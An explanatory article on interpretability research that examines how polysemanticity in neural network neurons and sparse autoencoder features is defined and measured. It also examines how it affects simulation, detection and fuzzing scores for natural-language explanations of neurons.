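# Polysemanticity as a Scored Property of Neuron Explanations, and Its Relation to Simulation Accuracy

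## What does it mean for a neuron to respond to several meanings?

A unit in a neural network, such as a neuron, is polysemantic when it responds to several kinds of input that have no evident connection, and monosemantic when it responds to only one kind. The distinction matters to people who try to understand a network by studying its parts, because they can't put a single label on a unit with several meanings. Researchers can score how polysemantic a unit is and, separately, how well a short written description predicts its behaviour. One would expect units with fewer meanings to get better descriptions, but this is difficult to show, partly because meanings are hard to count.

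A neuron is one unit in a layer of a neural network. For each input, it outputs one number, its activation. A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its neurons each output one activation per token. Nobody decides in advance what a neuron will respond to, so researchers run a large collection of text or images through the network and gather the neuron's top-activating examples, the inputs on which its activation is highest. A person or a language model then looks at those examples and writes an explanation, a short description in ordinary words of what makes the neuron activate. Another language model can test the explanation by predicting the activations from it.

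The same procedure works on units that were not in the original network, such as those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active units out of a much larger set, in the hope that each unit will have a single meaning. However, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows mathematically that SAE units can become polysemantic when features often occur together in the data.

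### Meanings as directions

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, offer a definition that relies less on intuition about which meanings are related. They take the images that most activate a neuron in a vision network, crop each one to the part that drives the activation, and feed the crops to a model such as CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors that point in similar directions when their meanings are similar. The neuron is polysemantic if the examples divide into subsets whose vectors point in clearly different directions. They measure this difference by splitting the examples into two clusters and comparing them. The same approach can be applied to text by replacing CLIP with a text-embedding model.

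A real example is neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, which responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other phrases. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that recognise compound expressions, pairs of words that mean something different together than apart. They found many that picked out their target almost perfectly. But when they tested these neurons on a much wider body of text, the neurons also activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

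Most of this does not appear in the neuron's top-activating examples. In 16 of the top 20 examples that Gurnee and colleagues took from 10 billion tokens, the neuron activated on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". An explanation based only on those examples would describe a fragment of German. The definition by directions has the same weakness if it is applied only to the strongest examples, because a neuron with dozens of meanings can then appear to have one or two.

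The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and changing those activations also changes the network's behaviour with respect to both. This would exclude a neuron whose activation for one of the concepts has no effect on the network's behaviour. A score based only on activating examples doesn't measure that effect.

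### Superposition is a different thing

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. People often use "superposition" to mean polysemanticity.

Both start from the idea that a network represents features, which are properties of the input, as directions in activation space. This space has one axis per neuron in a layer, and the layer's activations on a given input are a point in it. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and strength x₁, feature 2 has direction W₂ and strength x₂, and so on, the point is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Superposition means that the network represents more features than the space has dimensions.

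Take two neurons and three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. Then:

- neuron 1 = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃
- neuron 2 = 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃

Neuron 1 goes up with feature 1 and down with the other two. Neuron 2 goes up with feature 2 and down with feature 3. So each neuron responds to more than one feature, and with three features and two axes there is no way to give every feature a neuron of its own. (Negative responses count here. If the layer cut negative activations to zero, feature 3 would disappear altogether, and training would have to arrive at other directions.)

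A later layer can try to read a feature back by projecting the activations onto that feature's direction:

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout of feature 1 | Readout of feature 2 | Readout of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 only | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 only | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
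| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, all the errors are negative, and a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them. When two features are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

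Now take two neurons and only two features. With directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron would have one meaning. Turn both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the neurons become:

- neuron 1 = 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂
- neuron 2 = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂

Both neurons respond to both features, so they are polysemantic, and the top-activating examples of neuron 2 would be a mixture. But there is no superposition. Feature 1 is 0.71 times the sum of the two neurons' activations, and feature 2 is 0.71 times their difference (neuron 2 minus neuron 1). Both formulas stay correct when the features occur together.

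*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for distinguishing the cases. If the feature directions are the columns of a matrix W, the representation is in superposition when WᵀW has no inverse. For the three features, each row of WᵀW contains a 1 and two −0.5s, which add to zero, so there is no inverse. For the turned pair, WᵀW is the identity matrix. Turning the axes back gives each feature in the pair its own neuron, but no rotation can do this for the three features. Separating them takes at least three units, which is why sparse autoencoders have so many.

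### Why neurons end up sharing

The best-developed account is that networks are under pressure to store many sparse features in few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A linear version, without the ReLU, never represents more features than it has dimensions. The outcome depends on two terms in the training loss, one that falls as the network represents more features and one that rises when features interfere. Sparsity reduces the second term, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Larger layers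 can also hold far more features than the two-dimensional case suggests, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies the same trade-off in small models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) summarise its result in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*. The features that reduce the loss most get their own dimensions, the least useful may get none, and those in between share dimensions.

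Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of this in real language models. Three neurons in one layer each respond to "social security" and to many other things. None of them identifies the phrase reliably alone, but the sum of their activations separates it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Short phrases suit this scheme because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two never interfere with each other. This finding concerns early layers. In middle layers, the same team found neurons that seem to respond to only one thing, such as French text or code in the language Go, though they stress that rare extra meanings are hard to rule out.

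*What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop paper, uses theory and experiments to show that neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even when there are enough of them for every feature. Connections are random before training, so two features may by chance be most strongly connected to the same neuron. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a post on the same work, describes how training then strengthens this overlap. Regularisation (a penalty that keeps activations or weights small) and noise can both have this effect. Chance overlaps are common for the same reason that people in a group often share a birthday, which is that there are many possible pairs. If 1,000 features are assigned at random to 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features will share a neuron.

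The turned axes of the second calculation are another possible source. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) presents polysemanticity in general as a consequence of the freedom to change coordinates, which seems too strong for neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that an activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special and somewhat encourages features to line up with them, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. Turning the axes of such a layer changes what the network computes. In the residual stream, the channel through which a language model's layers pass information on, no such operation singles out any axis, so there is no reason to expect one meaning per coordinate. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) adds a cause specific to text, which is that tokenisers split words into pieces, and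 a piece such as the "he" of "Schönhe" may belong to many unrelated words.

These accounts can all be true at once. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, because the rival accounts also predict polysemantic neurons and because methods like sparse autoencoders can return interpretable features even without superposition. A high polysemanticity score does not show which cause was at work.

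### One concept or two?

Suppose a neuron activates on dogs and on wolves. An investigator could count one concept, "canines", or two, if they separate pets from wild animals. They still face this choice if they embed the examples, because the embeddings of dogs and wolves will point in slightly different directions, and somebody has to decide how large a difference is "clearly" different.

The choice can change a result substantially. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most active 30 percent for more than one class in a dataset. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the overlap between the two classes of the IMDB dataset, positive and negative film reviews, was above 60 percent, which the paper interprets as a high degree of polysemanticity. But a neuron that responds to talk about films would count as polysemantic by this measure, though most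 people would say it has one meaning. It is also unclear how to treat a neuron that responds to one word in several senses, a confusion that *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines.

Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They also consider defining it as any function of the input, which would admit "cat plus car" as a feature, or as any property people can understand, which would exclude properties that people do not yet understand. They admit that their preferred definition is slightly circular. It also makes the number of features a neuron responds to depend on the size of the network used as the standard. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model may have one neuron for text in capitals where a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting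 on the internet. By the larger model's standard, the small model's neuron mixes three features, though few readers of its examples would call it polysemantic.

Some go further and suspect that calling a neuron "polysemantic" means only that it doesn't match human categories. Someone who had never heard of prime numbers would see no pattern in a neuron that activates on 7, 13 and 31 but not on 9 or 15. Networks may well have concepts of this kind that nobody has named, and Barez and colleagues define "concept" in a way that allows for them. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the largest Pythia model they studied that activates on passive verbs, on the prepositions next to them and on certain past participles. No single grammatical category covers all of these, but the combination hardly looks random.

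If a neuron that seems to have several meanings actually detects one hidden concept, it should also respond to other examples of that concept, and researchers can test whether it does. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, describes a vision neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If the neuron detected sleekness, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should also activate it and appear when researchers generate many different images that activate it strongly. In experiments of this kind, only cats and cars appeared. One can still call "cat or car" a single concept of the network's own, but by that standard every neuron has exactly one meaning, and no neuron is polysemantic.

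The reply is convincing for cats and cars. It is weaker for abstract concepts, where it's much less clear what further examples would look like, and for neurons like the one for passive verbs, where the cases are already closely related. It also doesn't make the measurement independent of people, because CLIP learned its directions from pictures with human captions, so "different directions" means different by roughly human standards. This is less of a problem for written explanations, which have to use words that people already have. A neuron with one concept that nobody has named may be as hard to describe briefly as a neuron with four familiar ones.

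## How does simulation test an explanation, and why should several meanings lower the score?

A description of a neuron is useful if someone who has read it can predict where the neuron will activate. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) turned this into a test that needs no human reader. One language model writes the explanation, a second model, the simulator, predicts the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The paper applied the method to every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The models it used are now several generations old, but the method is still in use. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) applies it to SAE features with one of Google's Gemini Flash models as the simulator.

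### From excerpts to a score

The first step is to find text on which the neuron activates. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and picked the five containing the neuron's highest activations. They gave these to the explainer, GPT-4, as a list of tokens with the activation next to each one, and GPT-4 wrote a short description.

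The simulator was also GPT-4. It received the description and some new excerpts, this time without activations, and predicted an activation between 0 and 10 for each token. Only the description passes from the explainer to the simulator, so the simulator can't use any pattern the description leaves out.

Write aᵢ for the neuron's real activation on token i, sᵢ for the simulator's prediction, and ā and s̄ for the averages. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation:

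r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

The sums run over all tokens in all the scoring excerpts together. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, 0 if there is no linear relation between them, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions.

Suppose the explanation is "names of months" and the text is "The meeting moved from March to June". Here are the simulator's predictions and the real activations of two imaginary neurons:

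| | The | meeting | moved | from | March | to | June | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | |
| Neuron X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Neuron Y | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.56 |

Neuron X activates only on months, and its score drops slightly because the simulator wrongly predicted equal activations for March and June. Neuron Y also activates on "meeting", which the explanation doesn't mention, and this lowers its score much more.

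The predictions are tens and the real values are twos and fours, but this difference in scale doesn't affect the score. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the correlation unchanged, as Chen (2026) shows in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. The simulator has to predict the pattern of this neuron's activations, but not their usual size.

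### Which text to score on

A neuron that rarely activates is difficult to score on randomly chosen text. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a unit that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01 percent of tokens. Ten random 64-token excerpts would have about a 6 percent chance of containing a mention of either. Otherwise, every real activation would be zero, so the denominator of the correlation would be zero and the score would be undefined.

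Bills and colleagues therefore calculated most of their scores from five top-activating excerpts and five random ones for each neuron. The top excerpts ensure that the sample includes text where the neuron activates. The random ones can expose an explanation that is too broad, because a simulator given the explanation "nouns" will predict activity throughout ordinary text.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give another reason for the mixture. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, and the team still wanted to know how well the method would work if that problem were solved. A neuron's strongest activations presumably have more in common than its activations in general, so including them makes it easier for a neuron with several meanings to score well. The team therefore chose the standard scoring text partly to set polysemanticity aside, which is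 a problem for anyone who later wants to use the scores to study it.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the explanation captures what the neuron does for the rest of the network. The team had a second test for this, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions, let the network continue, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They then did the same with a constant, the neuron's average activation, in place of the predictions:

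ablation score = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the constant)

"Change" here means the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, averaged over the tokens. The score is 1 if the network behaves exactly as it does with the real activations, and 0 if the simulated activations are no better than the constant. Atkinson and Feucht describe this as the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute. The team found correlation a reasonable proxy and mostly relied on that. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, in case some wording improved the simulation but meant nothing to a human reader.

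### The results for GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 of these neurons in each, or 307,200 in total. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and Chen found an average of 0.16 in a random sample of 400 neurons. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line function of the other accounts for, so a score of 0.8 means that 64 percent of a neuron's variation is accounted for, and a score of 0.16 means under 3 percent. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply for larger models.

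The team suggested that an explanation might score low because the neuron represents many distinct concepts, or because it represents a single concept that people have no word for. Both are plausible, but a low score can also come from the explainer or the simulator. Human explanations still scored better than GPT-4's, and scores went up when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt.

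Lee and colleagues got a similar improvement just by changing the format of the prompt. They replaced the list of tokens and activations with ordinary text, followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron was most active. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it rose only from 0.121 to 0.124. The neurons in these comparisons had the same number of meanings before and after. The simulator also affects the score. When Chen kept GPT-4's explanations of the 400 neurons but simulated them with Jev, a commercial model from 2026, the average rose from 0.160 to 0.197. This gain is small, so the simulator's age is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores (the explanations were still from 2023).

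Another experiment by the OpenAI team suggests that scores depend heavily on the choice of unit. The team started with a random direction in the activation space of layer 10, then alternated between writing an explanation for it and adjusting the direction to raise the score. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. The comparison favours the directions, since the procedure directly optimised their score. Still, it shows that GPT-4 could explain and simulate some units well, but not most neurons. Training models with different activation functions also improved the scores.

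High scores also warrant some caution. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, found high error rates even among the method's highest-confidence explanations.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimate that scoring 100,000 SAE features on 100 excerpts each with the open model Llama 70B would cost about $18,700 if the simulator writes out its predictions one token at a time. A quicker version, which Bills and colleagues had already described, reads all the predictions from the model's internal probabilities in a single pass. This would cost about $3,600, but the providers of the leading closed models don't give access to those probabilities.

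Two simpler tests cost under $700 each. Both ask the language model for yes-or-no answers:

- In *detection*, the model reads the explanation and several excerpts, and decides for each excerpt whether the unit activates anywhere in it.
- In *fuzzing*, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In some excerpts the marks are on the tokens that really activate the unit, and in others they are on the wrong ones.

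The score is the share of correct answers. When the numbers of active and inactive excerpts differ, researchers often use balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two kinds. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

EleutherAI, a research organisation that released the first version of these tests in July 2024, found a Pearson correlation of 0.61 between the simulation score and the average of the fuzzing and detection scores. Paulo and colleagues later compared each test with simulation separately, using 800 explanations of SAE features from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. Fuzzing had a Pearson correlation with simulation of 0.74 and a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, of 0.75. For detection the figures were 0.46 and 0.44. The difference makes sense because simulation and fuzzing both depend on identifying the right tokens, whereas detection only requires identifying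 the right excerpt.

The disagreements can be large. In one of Paulo and colleagues' examples, an explanation about URLs (web addresses) that include a request for particular data scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. It's easy to see whether a marked piece of text belongs to a URL, but the simulator also had to guess which parts of the URL would activate the feature. Another explanation, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. A marked "is" clearly fits it, but so many sentences contain such a verb that the explanation does little to identify which excerpts activate the feature.

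None of the tests is obviously the correct one. When people rated 81 of the explanations, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. All of these comparisons use SAE features, which are inactive on nearly every token, so simulating one mostly means finding the few tokens where it is active. Fuzzing may be a worse substitute for simulation on ordinary neurons, where activation strength matters more.

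### What several meanings do to the correlation

The effect of polysemanticity is easiest to calculate for a neuron that is either on (1) or off (0). Suppose it is on whenever trigger A or trigger B is present, and that the two never occur on the same token. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) note in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this "A or B" model of polysemanticity is popular. Let p be the share of tokens on which the neuron is on, and a the share that contain trigger A. The explanation mentions only A, and the simulator follows it perfectly, so it predicts 1 on tokens that contain A and 0 on all others.

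The covariance of two such on-off quantities is the share of tokens on which both are 1, minus the product of their separate shares. Both are 1 on exactly the A tokens, so:

- covariance = a − pa = a(1 − p)
- variance of the neuron = p(1 − p)
- variance of the prediction = a(1 − a)

The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, which simplifies to:

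r = √[a(1 − p) / (p(1 − a))]

If the neuron is on for 1 percent of tokens and A accounts for half of those tokens, the score is 0.71. If A is one of five equally common triggers, the score is 0.45, and if it is one of ten, the score is 0.31. When p and a are both small, the formula is close to √(a/p), the square root of the share of the neuron's activations that the explanation covers.

A neuron with only one trigger can have a vague explanation, one that covers every token on which the neuron is on and an equal number on which it is off. An example is "names of months" for a neuron that responds only to the summer months, if these made up half of all mentions of months. The prediction is then 1 on a share b = 2p of the tokens. The same steps, with the neuron and the prediction swapped, give √[p(1 − b) / (b(1 − p))], which is 0.70.

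If an explanation lists every trigger, the predictions match the real activations exactly and the score is 1, no matter how many triggers there are.

| Neuron, on for 1% of tokens | Explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of triggers | Lists all of them | 1 |
| Two equal triggers | Gives one | 0.71 |
| Five equal triggers | Gives one | 0.45 |
| One trigger | Covers twice the true cases | 0.70 |
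| Two equal triggers | Gives one, and covers twice its true cases | 0.49 |

Simulation penalises an explanation for being incomplete or vague, not for polysemanticity itself. You can't tell from a score of 0.7 whether the neuron has a second meaning or the explanation describes its only meaning poorly.

Differences in activation strength also affect the score. Suppose a neuron has one trigger and the explanation describes it perfectly, but some activations are much stronger than others and the simulator can't predict which. Chen's formula for this case gives a score of 0.71 when the standard deviation of the activations equals their average, the same score the neuron with two triggers got when the explanation left one out. Differences in strength can also raise the score of an incomplete explanation. If B is as common as A but only half as strong, an explanation that mentions only A scores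 0.89, because weak activations contribute little to the correlation. A neuron with one dominant meaning and several faint ones could therefore have a high score and still be polysemantic.

There are still good reasons to expect polysemantic neurons to score lower in practice. The explainer sees only five excerpts. If those excerpts were a fair sample of the neuron's activations, they would include both of two equally common triggers about 94 percent of the time, but all of five equally common triggers only 4 percent of the time. Even an explainer that has seen all five triggers must fit them into a short explanation. But a neuron with a single concept, such as the one for passive verbs, can also be hard to describe, so researchers have to measure whether polysemantic neurons score lower, and by how much.

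### When all the top excerpts share one meaning

The calculations above assume that the scoring text contains A and B in their natural proportions, but a mixture of top and random excerpts may not. Suppose the neuron's top excerpts all contain A and none contain B. The explainer is then given only examples of A, so it describes only A. The top excerpts used for scoring also contain only A, so B can lower the score only if it happens to appear in the random excerpts.

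If a neuron is active on 0.1 percent of tokens, half of them because of B, there is a 73 percent chance that B doesn't occur in any of ten excerpts. The A-only explanation then scores 1. If the neuron is active on 1 percent of tokens, B would occur about three times. If each top excerpt also contains one A token beyond any that occur by chance, the score is about 0.85 instead of 0.71. It rises to about 0.95 if B activates the neuron half as strongly as A. The 0.95 figure is probably more realistic, because B would have reached the top excerpts if it activated the neuron as strongly as A. It looks like this could happen with the "Schönhe" neuron in Pythia.

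Vague explanations benefit too. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on units with known concepts by altering the correct labels in two ways. They either deleted half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, or added as many false positives as there were true ones, which makes it too broad. A good measure should score the altered labels lower in both cases. Correlation on evenly sampled inputs did so for more than 99 percent of units in each test. On a mixture of 25 top-activating and 25 random inputs, the score fell for 88 percent of units when labels were removed, but for only 60 percent when labels were added. EleutherAI makes the same complaint about simulation. If a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad, but it can still get a high correlation, presumably because the scoring text contains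 few other uses of the word.

Detection and fuzzing handle the first problem better if the active excerpts span the full range of activation strengths, as they usually do in Paulo and colleagues' experiments. If half of the active excerpts contain A and half contain B, a detection test using an explanation that mentions only A gets half of the active excerpts and all of the inactive ones right, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. If the explanation mentions only one of five equally common triggers, the balanced accuracy is 0.6. Vague explanations are still hard to catch, because a random inactive excerpt seldom contains the cases that the explanation wrongly includes.

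One of their SAE features shows the effect of leaving a meaning out. Given only the top examples, the explainer described "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or shields one thing from another. Given examples from the whole range, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The narrow explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the fuller one scored 0.95 and 0.93.

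More varied examples don't always help. Another feature responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers. Given the top examples, the explainer identified this pattern, and its explanation scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Given examples from the whole range, it produced an explanation about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, with no mention of food. This explanation scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than guessing. Someone who saw only the second result might have mistaken the feature for a polysemantic one.

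## How does a language model rate a neuron or its explanation for polysemanticity?

A low simulation score can mean that a neuron has several meanings or that its explanation is poor. One way to tell these apart is to ask a language model whether the neuron seems to have one meaning or several. Several research groups do this for SAE features, usually by asking for a rating from 1 to 5. The answer's usefulness depends on what the model reads before answering, which may be the written explanation, the activating examples, or a list of concepts that another method has matched to the unit.

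### Rating the explanation

There seems to be no published study in which a language model reads only a neuron's written explanation and rates how polysemantic it is. Rating the explanation alone would take the least compute, since it's often only a sentence long.

The main difficulty is that such a rater can't detect what the explainer left out. It would presumably find one meaning in the narrow explanation of Paulo and colleagues' "buffer" feature and at least two in the fuller explanation of the same feature. The rater can also overcount meanings, as with the explanation of their food feature that never mentioned food.

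Some methods discard extra meanings on purpose. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) starts from images that activate a vision neuron, keeps only those whose CLIP vectors are most alike, and asks a model what they have in common. This is a sensible way to get a clean label, but someone who read only the labels would conclude that almost every neuron has one meaning. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) writes one label per neuron by default, but a modified version can write several. For one neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the modified version's labels covered polka dots and metal textures, and added that the textures are mostly black and white. So the number of meanings a rater finds could depend on a setting in the explainer. (It's also debatable whether this neuron has two meanings or responds to one kind of black-and-white texture.)

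*NeuronScope* (2026) tries to keep a neuron's extra meanings. A language model first writes broad explanations, intended to miss as little as possible. Further steps split these into their smallest parts and group the parts by meaning. The result is a set of separate meanings, each with its own explanation, rather than a rating.

Asking a model to rate superposition from a neuron's explanation would make little sense. Showing superposition conclusively requires finding more features than there are neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, and a description of a single neuron doesn't contain that information.

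### Rating the activating examples

Several published prompts give the model examples of where the unit activates, and use one or both of two scales that the AI company Anthropic proposed in June 2024:

| Score | Activation consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear pattern, no exceptions | Varied contexts with an interesting common theme, such as feelings of togetherness |
| 4 | Clear pattern, one or two exceptions | High-level structure, such as return statements in code |
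| 3 | Clear pattern overall, but quite a few exceptions | A phrase, category or sentence structure, such as website URLs |
| 2 | Broad theme without much structure | One word in several languages or spellings, such as mentions of dogs |
| 1 | No pattern that the rater can see | One token, such as an opening bracket |

At Anthropic, people rated 100 SAE features without knowing which version of the SAE each came from. Their ratings showed no clear difference between the versions.

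Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, gave both scales to GPT-4o. They were comparing SAE features from Pythia and Mamba, two small language models with different designs, to find out what kinds of features the models share. For each feature, GPT-4o read ten top-activating excerpts of 17 tokens, with the activation next to each token. For the consistency scale, the prompt told it to answer with only a number and to "give this feature a monosemanticity score", so a high score means *less* polysemantic. The score that Dreyer and colleagues compute instead rises with polysemanticity.

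Other papers use the same scale with small changes. *Llama Scope* (2024) also asks only for a number. *Breaking the Block* (2025) has the model name the feature as well, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), which rates features on whole sequences, asks for a brief explanation before the score. A name or explanation makes the answer easier to check, because a reader can see which pattern the model reported.

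A model that reads examples can detect a meaning that an explainer would have left out, but only if the meaning appears in the examples. Suppose a second, unrelated meaning accounts for 10 percent of a unit's activations, and the ten excerpts are a fair sample. There is a 35 percent chance that no excerpt shows the second meaning, in which case the unit gets a 5, and a 58 percent chance that one or two do, in which case it gets a 4. Even if the second meaning accounts for 20 percent, the unit gets a 4 or a 5 about two times out of three. With top-activating excerpts, the rating will be even higher if the second meaning activates the unit more weakly than the first.

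Another problem is that no score at the lower end of the scale quite fits a neuron with two clear patterns, such as one that responds equally to cats and cars. A score of 1 seems wrong, and 3 fits only if the rater treats cats as the pattern and cars as exceptions. A unit that activates on nothing in particular gets a 1, though it's odd to say that it has many meanings. Wang and colleagues seem to treat the two cases as one. They manually inspected many Pythia features with no good match in Mamba and called them "predominantly polysemantic", but they describe activation with no discernible pattern.

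Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o's ratings track a real property of the features. Wang and colleagues measured how well each Pythia feature matched its closest counterpart in Mamba, using the correlation between their activations on the same text. The monosemanticity scores divided the features almost cleanly at a correlation of about 0.2, and GPT-4o, without access to the correlations, rated the features below that point as lacking a pattern. (The chart's caption gives the scale as 1 for "No" to 2 for "Yes", but the prompt has five levels, so it's unclear how the team converted the scores.) This is better evidence that the ratings separate interpretable features from noise than that they separate features with one meaning from features with two.

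### Rating a list of concepts

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, rate something closer to a written explanation. Their units are directions in the weights of CLIP's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of an image. They match each direction with a short list of phrases from a large dictionary, and each phrase has a weight. For one direction the list is "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". GPT-5-mini reads the phrases and weights, names the theme in up to five words or answers "none", and gives a monosemanticity score:

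- 1: unrelated or incoherent
- 2: weakly related, or several meanings
- 3: partly related, with a vague or mixed theme
- 4: mostly coherent, with minor outliers
- 5: clearly coherent, with one unambiguous meaning

Again, a higher score means less polysemantic. The weights let the rater see whether an odd phrase is central or marginal, which ordinary explanations don't show. The list also requires no example images, so it doesn't depend on which images someone collected.

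The rating depends heavily on how the list of phrases was chosen. Gentile and colleagues compared three ways of choosing phrases for the same directions. Taking the phrases most similar to the direction produced very coherent lists that left much of the direction unexplained. An algorithm that chose each phrase to account for what was still missing reproduced the direction well, but GPT-5-mini rated its lists as less coherent. The team's own algorithm compromises by giving extra credit to phrases that resemble those already on the list. This makes explanations easier to read, as intended, but it also favours lists that look monosemantic, so a high score is weak evidence that the direction itself has only one meaning.

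The items in a list can also share a pattern unrelated to meaning. One direction's phrases include "csps", "say so", "sds" and "stps", and Gentile and colleagues label it as the letter S. A rater who looks only for a shared meaning could easily give this a 1. *fmxcoders* (2026) addresses this by having GPT-4o-mini score, from 0 to 1, whether a feature's top tokens share a high-level concept and, separately, whether they share a surface pattern. It counts a feature as semantic if the concept score is above 0.7 and the surface score is below 0.3, and as a surface feature if these conditions are reversed. A low concept score therefore doesn't make a feature polysemantic, because its tokens may share a consistent spelling pattern.

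### Three invented explanations

Here is how the scale in *From Weights to Concepts* might apply to three made-up explanations of neurons, if a model had only the text:

| Explanation | Likely score | What the neuron could be |
|---|---|---|
| "References to chess" | 5 | A neuron with one meaning |
| "Chess, German surnames and the word *because*" | 1 | A neuron with three meanings |
| "Words related to people's activities and social situations" | 3 to 5 | A neuron with one broad meaning, several narrow ones, or none |

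The explanation about social situations is hard to rate. A rater who looks for unrelated items won't find any and may give it a 5. A rater who thinks the theme is too loose to count as one unambiguous meaning may give it a 3. Either rating is consistent with the scale, because a 3 covers both vague themes and mixed ones. Polysemanticity is about mixed themes, whereas vagueness is a property of the description.

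The same explanation could describe very different neurons. One neuron might activate on almost any mention of people doing something together, and another only on wedding speeches, football commentary and complaints about queues. An explainer that has to give a short answer may well write "social situations" for both. Splitting that explanation into parts, as *NeuronScope* does, wouldn't help, since the separate meanings are no longer in it.

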